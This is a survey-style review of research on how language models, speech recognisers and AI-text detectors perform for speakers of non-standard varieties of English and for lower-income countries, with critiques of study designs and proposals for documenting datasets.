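A chatbot can interpret a message correctly and still give an insulting reply. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, using informal messages in ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean.

They first counted how many of each variety's distinctive features appeared in GPT-3.5's replies. The replies to standard American messages had 78% as many as the messages themselves, and those to standard British messages had 72%. The figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan and 2–4% for the other five varieties. Nearly all the British features that GPT-3.5 kept are also grammatical in American English, so the 72% figure overstates how much distinctively British usage it preserved.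 British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but only 5% of the replies to them.

Replying in standard English is not necessarily a fault. Many Jamaicans would find it odd if a chatbot answered them in an imitation of Jamaican English. So Fleisig and colleagues also asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, they rated GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight as:

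- 25% more demeaning
- 19% more stereotyping
- 15% more condescending
- 9% worse at understanding the message
- 10% more respectful

The last result does not fit easily with the first three. The researchers suggest that participants may associate standard English with respect.

Two features of the design make these comparisons uncertain. First, the type of message differed between varieties. The Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan and Nigerian messages were personal letters, the standard American and British ones were Reddit posts, and the Singaporean ones were text messages. A chatbot has more chances to sound condescending when replying to a letter about someone's family than to a Reddit post about parking. Second, each group of speakers rated only replies to its own variety. If Indian participants were stricter raters than British ones, the replies to Indian English would look worse even if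 they were just as good.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is less prone to these problems because the same groups rated both models. But it covers only replies in which the researchers told the model to imitate the writer's style. Across the eight non-standard varieties, GPT-4's imitations were rated 10% higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension and 14% higher for stereotyping. One Singaporean participant called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply "slightly cringeworthy". Stereotyping rose even more for the two standard varieties, by 39%, so the gap between the groups narrowed only because replies to American and British users got worse.

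### How models judge people by their dialect

Employers or courts might use a model to assess people who never talk to it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge a speaker's character from recordings in two dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard American translation of each. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They gave each version to a model without mentioning race and measured how likely it was to describe the writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

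The researchers also used 4,000 unpaired tweets, half in each variety. Paired tweets isolate the effect of dialect, while unpaired ones are closer to real use, because people who write differently often write about different things. The results were broadly the same. Across 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, writers of African American English came off worse:

- The models linked them with less prestigious jobs.
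- In imaginary trials with a tweet as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of them, compared with 62.1% of writers of standard American English.
- When the crime was first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty over a life sentence for 27.7% of them, compared with 22.8%.

The team also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not fully explain the results. The trials are very artificial, since no court would decide a case from one tweet. They show that dialect can change a model's judgement, but not how large the effect would be in a case with real evidence.

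Hofmann and colleagues also say that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people. That comparison is weak because the human participants had chosen adjectives for African Americans as a named group, whereas the models judged people who wrote particular tweets. People, too, might judge the writers of those tweets more harshly than the named group. The researchers could have tested this by showing people the same tweets.

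When the researchers named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. A developer who tested these models by naming racial groups would have missed the prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues may have encountered the same problem, because a polite reply does not show how the model would rank the writer for a job. Native speakers did not find GPT-3.5's replies to African American English more stereotyping than its replies to standard English, though they did for the other seven varieties.

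### Comprehension has improved more than portrayal

Larger models understand non-standard varieties better. Hofmann and colleagues found that perplexity on African American English fell as models grew, and the larger of the two translation models in Multi-VALUE had slightly smaller dialect gaps for three of four languages. But BESSTIE and EnDive both still found gaps between varieties in 2025.

Future test scores could overstate progress toward equal performance. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in standard American English and 80% in Nigerian English, and its successor answers 98% and 96%. The gap has fallen from ten points to two, but Nigerian users still get twice as many wrong answers. This is a great improvement for an occasional user, but the ratio still matters to a hospital that relies on the model thousands of times a day, so researchers should report error rates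 as well as scores.

In Hofmann's tests, larger models understood African American English better but had stronger hidden prejudice against its writers, even though they showed less prejudice when African Americans were named explicitly. The trend with size is uncertain because the largest size class seems to have contained only one model. GPT-3.5, which was trained on human preferences, described African Americans more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3, which was not, but its hidden stereotypes did not change significantly. Hofmann writes in the paper's discussion that models with this training have stronger hidden prejudice, but the direct comparison does not support this.

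*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences in seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian, with their standard German equivalents. All the models linked dialect speakers with negative traits and made less favorable decisions about them. Unlike in the American tests, the bias grew when researchers explicitly described someone as a dialect speaker. Perhaps developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes about race but not about dialect speakers. If so, they may also have overlooked regional and class varieties of English that attract less attention than African American English.

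These results all come from models released by 2025, and newer models have improved at most tasks. Testing newer models on the paired tweets would be an easy way to check whether their hidden judgements have improved too. The most useful version of the test would give the model a realistic job application, change only the dialect of the personal statement, and record whether the model selects the applicant for an interview.

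### The same question about different countries

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models for 11 World Bank statistics about each of roughly 200 countries, such as population, unemployment and the share of women in parliament. They measured the error as:

error = |model's answer − correct answer| ÷ the larger of the two

If a country has 10 million people and the model's answer is 8 million, the error is 0.2. A perfect answer has an error of 0, and errors cannot exceed 1.

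| Group of countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

All 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest errors were all low-income. Some models attributed their answers to the World Bank, but those answers had an average error of 0.465, no better than the rest.

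The questions were worded identically but varied in difficulty between countries. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model could answer "100%" for Denmark, Japan and Canada without having learned anything about them. The error formula also gives more weight to small absolute mistakes when the correct figure is low. If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. The same mistake about a country that emits 15 tonnes would give an error of less than 0.01. This may partly explain why carbon dioxide was one of the statistics with the largest gaps between regions.

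These problems do not explain the whole gap, because it appeared for most of the 11 statistics. The researchers also left out answers with no usable number, about 11% of the total. If models declined to answer more often about poor countries, the published figures would understate how much less useful the models are for questions about those countries.

### Newer tests of country knowledge

Later studies have found similar gaps on other tasks. *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions over ten years. Models scored higher on regions with higher GDP, higher human development and more years of schooling. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it tested judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, by Bhagat, Vasisht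 and Pruthi, found that five models produced richer travel advice and stories for wealthier countries.

These questions are closer to everyday use than national statistics, but the comparison between countries is less controlled. An election in France and a flood in Papua New Guinea are different events, and one may be harder to ask about. TiEBe takes its events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries, so it leaves out regions where volunteers have recorded too few events.

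Wealth does not fully explain the regional differences. In *ListQA*, results for Africa and Asia were weak regardless of the model's size or developer, while South America was among the regions where models did best, along with North America and Europe, even though several Asian countries are much richer than any in South America. The differences may partly reflect which topics Wikipedia covers in lists.

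A more direct explanation is how often a topic appears in the training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models recall facts better as they get larger and as the topic becomes more frequent. The World Bank publishes one population figure for Chad and one for the United States, but thousands of news articles repeat the American one. This difference in frequency would explain why models learn some rows of the same tables better than others. It also suggests that as models get larger, they will keep getting better at recalling facts about Chad, but will still recall facts about the United States better.

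*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that models need more computing at answer time for under-represented cultures. Even if accuracy is equal, users from those cultures who pay by the amount of text a model generates might therefore pay more for a correct answer.

### What web search changes

WorldBench tested two versions of the same model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, one of which could search the internet before answering. Search reduced the average error from 0.416 to 0.231. It also reduced the gap between the best and worst income groups from 0.15 to 0.02, no more than Moayeri and colleagues would expect if countries were grouped at random.

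This test covered only one model, and the questions suited search unusually well because the World Bank puts these statistics online for nearly every country. Search would help much less with the opening hours of a county office in Kenya if the office has no website. Search also cannot correct a source. If most pages about a small country come from foreign travel writers, a model that searches will repeat what they wrote.

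In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) asked models to explain sarcastic remarks in different varieties of English. Letting the models search for outside information reduced failures caused by missing local context. For example, a model can look up an unfamiliar Australian politician mentioned in a remark.

Every question in WorldBench names a country, but real users often don't. Someone in Nairobi who asks for the emergency number expects the Kenyan one, yet a model with access to that number could still answer "911". Web search will not help unless the model first recognizes that the answer depends on the user's location, so tests also need questions that don't name a country.

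### How an average can hide a poorly served group

Companies and benchmark makers usually combine results into one score, so they have to decide how much weight to give each group. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) introduces a measure that makes this choice explicit. The measure was designed for languages but works equally well for varieties of English.

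First, they divide a system's performance for each group by the best possible performance. This gives the group's utility, u, between 0 and 1. Where nobody knows the best possible performance, they use the best that any group has received. Then they give each group a weight based on its number of speakers, n:

weight of a group = n^τ ÷ (the sum of n^τ for all groups)

overall score = the sum of weight × u for all groups

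The exponent τ (tau) ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, every speaker counts equally, so large groups dominate. At 0, every group counts equally. Values in between still favor large groups, but less strongly.

In an invented example, a chatbot serves speakers of three varieties of English.

| Variety | Speakers | Utility | Weight if τ = 1 | Weight if τ = 0.5 | Weight if τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 196 million | 0.95 | 65.3% | 53.8% | 33.3% |
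| B | 100 million | 0.90 | 33.3% | 38.5% | 33.3% |
| C | 4 million | 0.40 | 1.3% | 7.7% | 33.3% |
| Overall score | | | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

With τ = 1, the chatbot scores 0.93, although it fails speakers of C most of the time. Raising C's utility from 0.40 to 0.90 would greatly improve the service for 4 million people but add less than 0.01 to the overall score. Raising A's utility from 0.95 to 0.97 would add about twice as much, so a company that wanted the highest score would work on A. With τ = 0, the improvement for C would add 0.17, and the improvement for A would add less than 0.01.

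Counting every group equally also has a problem, because the score then depends on what counts as a group. If linguists split A into a northern and a southern variety, both with a utility of 0.95, the score with τ = 0 rises from 0.75 to 0.80 without any change in the chatbot. With τ = 1, the score stays the same. Varieties of English have no clear borders, so a company could raise its score by dividing its best-served users into more groups.

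Blasi and colleagues applied the measure within Arabic and Swahili, using question-answering tests in spoken varieties of each. The utility for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania was about 10% lower than for speakers in Kenya, a difference that a single score for Swahili would hide. Blasi and colleagues also point out that performance and usefulness may not rise together. A translator that gets 80% of sentences right may be good enough for a restaurant menu but not for instructions on taking medicine.

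The overall score can't show how unequal a service is, whatever the value of τ. With τ = 0, for example, three varieties with a utility of 0.75 each would get the same overall score as A, B and C. Developers can reveal the differences by publishing every group's score next to the average, along with the number of test questions each group's score is based on.

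## Harm in use, and how far the skew causes it

Audits of commercial products reflect everyday use more closely than laboratory tests. The best-known audits cover speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, and AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a document. Early audits found large gaps between groups of users. Later tests have mostly confirmed the gap in speech recognition, but their results for detectors conflict.

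### Speech recognition for Black and white Americans

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 clips from each group, 19.8 hours in total, and matched them by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. Their measure was the word error rate:

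word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product had the lowest rates (27% and 15%) and Apple's had the highest (45% and 23%). The rate was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women. Error rates were above 50%, high enough that the transcript may be useless, for 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of white speakers' clips.

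The researchers also compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, such as "and then a lot of the". The average error rates were about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the products had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, not vocabulary or grammar. They call the gap on these phrases equally large. That is true of the ratio, but the difference fell from 16 percentage points to about 10.

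Grammar may contribute more to speech recognition errors than previously thought. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than shortening "test" to "tes'" did.

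The main objection to the 2020 study is that the white speakers lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so some of the gap could be regional. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge this, but also found that errors rose with the number of African American English features in a clip. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest of these features, and their median error rate of 20% was close to the 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites.

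In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), Scott, Liang and colleagues removed the regional difference by using only speakers from Washington State. They tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM in 2022 and found average error rates of 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 23% for Mexican American speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. The gap between Black and white speakers therefore appeared within one region too, but its size is uncertain. Each group had only four speakers, who read out words in a fixed sentence, and IBM's product made as many errors for white speakers as for Black speakers.

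### Later tests of speech recognition

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it measured the gap in error rate between a standard accent, either American or southern British, and the accent with the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for speakers from Vietnam. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, a collection of accents from the British Isles, it widened again with the most recent releases.

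Sixteen systems are too few to detect a modest trend, because the correlation between release date and gap would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The systems also came from developers with different aims. In the worst setback, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 percentage points between an OpenAI model and the next system in the series, which Meta built to cover more than 1,000 languages. People who kept using OpenAI's model would not have noticed any change.

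Two other audits covered more countries. *Earnings-22* (2022) used recordings of companies' earnings calls. Across four cloud providers, calls from Asia had the largest accuracy gap relative to calls from English-speaking countries. *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) tested popular services on more than 2,700 English speakers born in 171 countries. It found that accuracy was related to how closely the speaker's birth country aligned politically with the United States, even after accounting for several linguistic differences. Political alignment can hardly affect a speech recogniser directly, so it probably stands in for something else, such as trade, migration or the amount of recorded speech available.

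### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

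Many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing because language models tend to choose predictable words. Learners with a limited vocabulary also write predictable text. To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the share flagged fell to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%. This fits the explanation, but ChatGPT had reworded the American essays, so flagging them was not clearly a mistake.

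The study was small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and all the TOEFL essays came from one Chinese educational forum. The two groups of writers also differed in age and topic. The study did not test Turnitin's detector, which many universities use. According to *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023), Turnitin reported no such bias in its own tests on longer texts.

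Later tests have produced conflicting results:

- Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to an editing company. For manuscripts written before ChatGPT, the share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Professional editing lowered one detector's rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 25% to 32%. There was no comparison group of native writers, and one of the researchers works for the editing company.
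- Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech. Nor was those writers' text more predictable than native speakers' text.
- *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 detectors flagged English learners' essays more often.
- Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT. They found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

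The admissions study is the best evidence about a current commercial product, since its essays came from real applicants and many were written before ChatGPT. But applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than most learners, and the main analysis counted only GPTZero's high-confidence results. Together, the tests no longer support a general claim that detectors are biased against non-native writers. Some detectors are too inaccurate to use, while others rarely flag human writing.

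Non-native writers may still be at risk of being flagged if they use AI to translate or correct their own work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that GPTZero flagged 38–49% of research abstracts with light AI edits, and Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged 64–80%. Whether that is an error depends on the university's or journal's rules on such edits.

### Cases and anecdotes

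There is much less evidence of what institutions do with these systems. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes an American instructor who noticed that Turnitin's detector kept flagging international students. It flagged most of one paper that the instructor had helped a student outline and draft. This anecdote does not show how often such mistakes occur or how many students were punished.

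None of the audits above followed decisions by a school, employer or social media platform outside the United States. Tonneau's example of a detector that removes innocent Pakistani posts is hypothetical. Koenecke and colleagues mention software that evaluates job interviews as a possible source of harm but give no actual case. Platforms could provide better evidence by publishing how often they restore English posts on appeal in each country. A high rate in Nigeria, for example, would suggest that moderators or their software often misjudge Nigerian posts.

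### Does authors' location shape the data?

The skew in authorship can cause these harms only if authors' location affects which data they collect. The catalogue by Nwatu and colleagues allows a rough test of this. The middle column of the table shows how often institutions in each country make datasets about their own country. The last column shows that country's share of all associations between datasets and countries, counting only records with a known producer. If location made no difference, the two figures would be similar.

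| Country | Share of its institutions' work that is about that country | Country's share of all associations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.5% | 14.4% |
| China | 61.5% | 8.5% |
| India | 51.3% | 5.3% |
| Brazil | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Nigeria | 27.6% | 0.9% |
| Egypt | 11.5% | 1.3% |

Institutions in all six countries favour their own country, and the effect is weakest in the United States. The Nigerian and Egyptian figures are rough because they rest on only 29 and 52 associations. Even so, the pattern is strong enough to suggest that more Nigerian authors would lead to more Nigerian data.

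The table combines all languages, so it is less informative about English. Chinese institutions may work on China mainly because they work on Chinese, and 89% of the country associations for Chinese-language datasets are with China. When these researchers need English data, they may well use American text. The table also leaves out most of the catalogue's English datasets because they have no explicit country.

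### Did English data move when authorship did?

The recent rise in Chinese authorship at the ACL's annual meeting can be used to test what determines the geography of English data. The American share of those data should have fallen if the cause is authors' location, but stayed much the same if the cause is the web, the market or established benchmarks.

Nobody seems to have published the figures needed for this test. Nwatu and colleagues make no claims about change over time because they did not check whether their software finds dataset papers equally well in every period. The recorded American share could therefore fall simply because the software missed more American datasets in recent papers.

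There is some indirect evidence. Chinese institutions account for 6.8% of the catalogue's associations between producers and represented countries, compared with 21.3% for American institutions. But the catalogue covers papers from 1952 to 2025, so most of it predates the shift. Most questions in ListQA, a benchmark published in 2026, still concern North America. This is consistent with the view that the geographic focus of English data has not changed, but it is only one benchmark.

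The claim that English data have stayed American despite the shift in authorship is plausible but unproven. A proper test would compare random samples of English dataset papers from, say, 2019 and 2025. Readers who did not know the study's purpose would record where each dataset's makers worked and where its text, speakers and annotators came from. They would also count the papers that give no location, because a change in how often papers report it could look like a change in the data.

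### Does data coverage predict performance?

Systems often do worse for groups with less data, but those groups also tend to be poorer and have less internet access. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) counted how often the names of ten large cities in each region appeared in a sample of training text. The counts had a correlation of 0.8 with how closely gains in models' general ability matched gains in simulating people from each region. The paper concludes that imbalances in the data explain the regional differences, but the calculation does not control for wealth or internet access, which could both affect how much people write about a city and how much reliable survey data exists for checking the simulations.

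*Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) compared economic, social and linguistic explanations for gaps between regional dialects in translation and speech recognition. Training data had a significant effect, but the effect was not consistent across models or languages. Mojarad and Tang also cite a study of Irish in which speech recognition remained unequal across dialects even though the training data gave them equal weight.

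Differences between languages could explain some of the gap in speech recognition. German is closer to English than Vietnamese is, and *Earnings-22* found that calls from Germanic-language countries were transcribed about as accurately as those from English-speaking ones. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) examined this explanation and found that all the models it tested kept native and non-native speech clearly separate in their internal representations. But this separation could also arise because the models were trained on less non-native speech. Distance from English also cannot explain the gap between Black and white Americans, who are nearly all native speakers.

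Experiments that change the training data are more convincing evidence of cause than correlations. When Jurgens and colleagues trained a language identification program on more varied text, it found more posts from under-represented groups, and extra Indian text made Google's MuRIL better at recognising Indian names. These results show that data can affect performance, but not how much of today's gaps it explains. To measure that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of, say, Nigerian speech and compare the gaps.

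The detector results are poor evidence that the skew causes harm. If a language model has seen little Indian English, it should find Indian English harder to predict, and a detector that looks for predictable text should flag it less often. Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged the writing of English learners more often, because its simple wording made it easier to predict. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) similarly argues that detectors respond to how typical a text is. Training models on a more balanced set of English texts might therefore do little to protect learners from being wrongly flagged.

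### Do performance gaps lead to worse treatment?

There is some direct evidence of harm from speech recognition. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2021 study by Mengesha and colleagues in which African Americans said recognition errors made them feel "othered" and they changed how they spoke to be understood. For someone who cannot type, an unusable transcript is itself a failure of service. The effect on jobs, medical care or court cases is much less certain, because it depends on whether anyone checks the transcript.

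The admissions study shows that unequal treatment can also arise without a gap in accuracy. The programme banned AI-written essays but used no detector. Its staff could often recognise AI writing, though much less accurately than commercial detectors, and gave lower ratings to essays they suspected. Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay reduced an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, after accounting for about 400 characteristics.

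In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic applicants. An equal penalty for each flagged essay would fall more heavily on international applicants. More accurate software would not settle whether this is unfair. Some would say it is, because people writing in a second language need help more, while others would say the programme simply enforced rules that applied to everyone.

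### Other explanations for the skew

Apart from authors' location, the simplest explanation for the skew is the volume of text on the web. Developers train on what people publish, and people in rich countries publish more. This explains much of the skew in web corpora, but in Dunn's worldwide comparison, population, income and internet access together accounted for only about a third of the variation between countries. It explains the skew in benchmarks less well, because their makers can choose what to include.

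Funding and university capacity could explain why some countries have few datasets. Nwatu and colleagues found more datasets about high-income countries and about countries with more universities. However, the correlation with universities does not adjust for population, and large countries tend to have more of most things, including universities. Outsiders also made most of the datasets about Nigeria and Egypt, so data about a country does not depend only on local capacity.

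Reviewers may prefer papers that use established English benchmarks, which would give authors everywhere a reason to use American data. The best evidence for this is indirect, because it concerns what developers choose to test rather than what reviewers demand. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in developers' technical reports covered a range of accents, whereas mainstream American English was always represented. They argue that developers notice when a new system gets worse at American English but not when it gets worse at other varieties. An experiment could test reviewers' preferences directly by sending them the same paper with either an American or a Kenyan dataset and comparing the scores.

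Commercial demand would favour the customers who spend most. In Faisal's study of question-answering datasets, the size of a country's economy predicted its coverage better than population did, which fits this explanation. But economic size also affects how much news coverage a country receives and how many researchers it employs. The earnings calls are a counterexample, because the services did worst on calls from Asia even though companies that hold such calls are not poor customers. Perhaps the Asian companies are too small a part of the market, or developers did not test on their speech.

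These explanations can all be true at once. Commercial demand may determine which benchmarks matter, and reviewers may then reward authors for using them. The web is probably the main cause of the skew in training text, while researchers' choices matter more for labelled data.

### Will larger models close the gaps?

If larger models close the gaps on their own, developers have less reason to collect new data. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) offers some evidence that they do. It took the questions each model had answered correctly in standard American English and asked them again in other varieties of English. The table shows how many each model then got wrong.

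| Test and variety | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), Indian English | 13.1% | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), Singaporean English | 16.6% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), Indian English | 18.5% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), Singaporean English | 21.5% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

Gemma, the smallest model, did worst throughout, but GPT-4o mini was no better than Mistral on MMLU. The design exaggerates the losses. Standard American English scores 100% by definition, so any inconsistency in a model's answers lowers only the other varieties' scores. Rewording the questions within standard English would show how much of the loss is unrelated to dialect.

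Step-by-step reasoning may narrow the gap between dialects more than model size does. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) found that prompting GPT-4o to work step by step reduced its gap between standard and African American English from about 0.116 to 0.043. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the largest models tested, still did much worse on African American English than on standard English.

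Other results suggest that improving a model overall does not always narrow the gap. Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained speech models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently handle the two dialect features better. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found that larger open models were more accurate, but found no reliable evidence that they had a smaller gap between English and other languages. That result may not apply to varieties of English, which share most of their words and grammar.

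A model may also understand a variety and still treat American English as the default. In *DialectLLM* (2026), models' ability to recognise and produce dialects rose with size and then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.1 identified only 33% of Canadian English conversations correctly and labelled 31% as American. Some short conversations could have been either, so some of the American labels were reasonable.

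As models grow, they will probably keep making fewer mistakes with every variety of English. But the evidence does not show that size alone will make error rates equal across varieties, and developers who test mainly on American English will not know whether they are equal.

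## Remedies for the data and the research agenda

If larger models do not equalise error rates on their own, either the data or researchers' reasons for choosing it must change. Recording where existing data came from is the easiest step. Collecting new data is harder, and persuading researchers to use it may be harder still.

### Describing a dataset

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every dataset should come with a data statement, a description of whose language it contains and who labelled it. The full version covers:

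- why the makers chose these texts
- the language variety
- the age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social class of the speakers and annotators
- when, where and for whom people wrote or spoke

Papers that reuse the dataset would include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

To show how data statements could help, Bender and Friedman imagine a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts an American program for spotting outbreaks from tweets. The program works badly because its language identification component was trained only on edited American and British English, so it discards most of Abuja's tweets as "not English". A data statement for that component would have let the hospital's staff notice the mismatch before they relied on the program. The example is plausible, since Jurgens and colleagues found real language identification programs making this kind of mistake. But it is hypothetical,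 and Bender and Friedman say that nobody could test the effects of data statements until they were widely used.

They estimate that writing a statement takes two to three hours once the makers have the information. Gathering it can take much longer, and asking annotators about their backgrounds may require ethics board approval.

Bender and Friedman also imagine a second scenario, in which data statements backfire. The ACL makes standardised statements compulsory in 2028. The number of papers from under-represented regions then falls sharply, because conferences reject papers with incomplete statements. Other researchers stop making datasets, because it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. Bender and Friedman therefore recommend widespread voluntary use and mentoring before any standard is set.

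The Bender Rule is much easier to follow, since naming the language takes a single word. Even so, *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) warned that its count of research on English was probably too low because many papers never mention the language. *Square One Bias in NLP* (2022) avoided this problem by having people read the papers. It found that 69% of the 461 papers presented orally at ACL 2021 tested their methods only on English.

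Labeling a dataset as English does not show which country its text came from. The original data statement does not directly require a country either, although the place of writing and a standard language tag such as "en-US" often reveal it. Nwatu and colleagues want dataset makers to state the represented countries explicitly and platforms such as Hugging Face to add standard fields for them. AtlasNLP's fields could serve as a model because they separate represented countries from producer countries and mark evidence as explicit or inferred.

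### An example with country fields

The table is a short data statement for an invented dataset. It follows the 2021 version of the format from *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) and adds AtlasNLP's country fields and one for annotators.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To train and test programs that judge whether a restaurant review is positive or negative |
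| Contents | 8,000 public online reviews of restaurants in Lagos and Abuja, written in 2024 and 2025 |
| Language variety | en-NG: Nigerian English, with some words of Nigerian Pidgin |
| Writers | About 3,000 accounts; age, gender, ethnicity and first language unknown |
| Annotators | Six graduates aged 22 to 35; first languages Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa |
| Labelling | Three annotators per review, with all three judgements kept |
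| Processing | Removed names and telephone numbers, and reviews of fewer than five words |
| Limitations | Mostly urban customers with internet access; very little from rural areas |
| Represented country | Nigeria (explicit) |
| Producer countries | Nigeria and Canada |
| Annotators' country of residence | Nigeria |

A developer in Ghana could see at once that the dataset contains no Ghanaian reviews. Writing "unknown" is also useful when information is missing. Bender and colleagues ask authors to state such gaps, and they advise against guessing writers' gender from their names. When a dataset has few annotators, they suggest giving ranges, like the age ranges above, so that readers cannot identify anyone.

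AtlasNLP has no field for the annotators' country, but one would be worth adding.

The objections to country fields are good reasons to add more local detail, but not to leave the country out. The main one is that a country is not a culture. "Nigeria" covers hundreds of languages and very different ways of life, and these reviewers are people who eat in city restaurants and post about it. Nwatu and colleagues make this point themselves and warn against using their catalogue to rank countries. They also worry that developers might use a documented shortage of data to excuse poor performance.

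### How often authors provide these details

Most of the datasets in AtlasNLP have no recorded country, and details about annotators are also incomplete. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers gave the source of recruits for 90% of annotation tasks and the number of items for 86%, but the annotators' proficiency in the language for only 24%. Annotator instructions were available for 34% of tasks.

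The ACL has tried to improve reporting with a checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each annotation task by the share of relevant details that its paper reported. Scores rose from 2018 to 2021, then more slowly after the ACL introduced the checklist in 2022. More papers were using people to evaluate models, a kind of annotation that authors describe less fully, but this does not fully explain the slowdown, because scores for tasks that created datasets levelled off at about the same time.

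This does not show that the checklist failed. It may have formalised habits that authors were already adopting, and a similar checklist at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had appeared a year earlier. Four years on either side of the change are also too few to predict confidently what would have happened without it.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examines the checklist responses for 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers. The checklist's 23 questions include whether authors documented the languages and demographic groups in their data, whether they described annotators' demographic and geographic characteristics, how they obtained consent, and whether pay was adequate for the annotators' country of residence. None asks which country the text came from.

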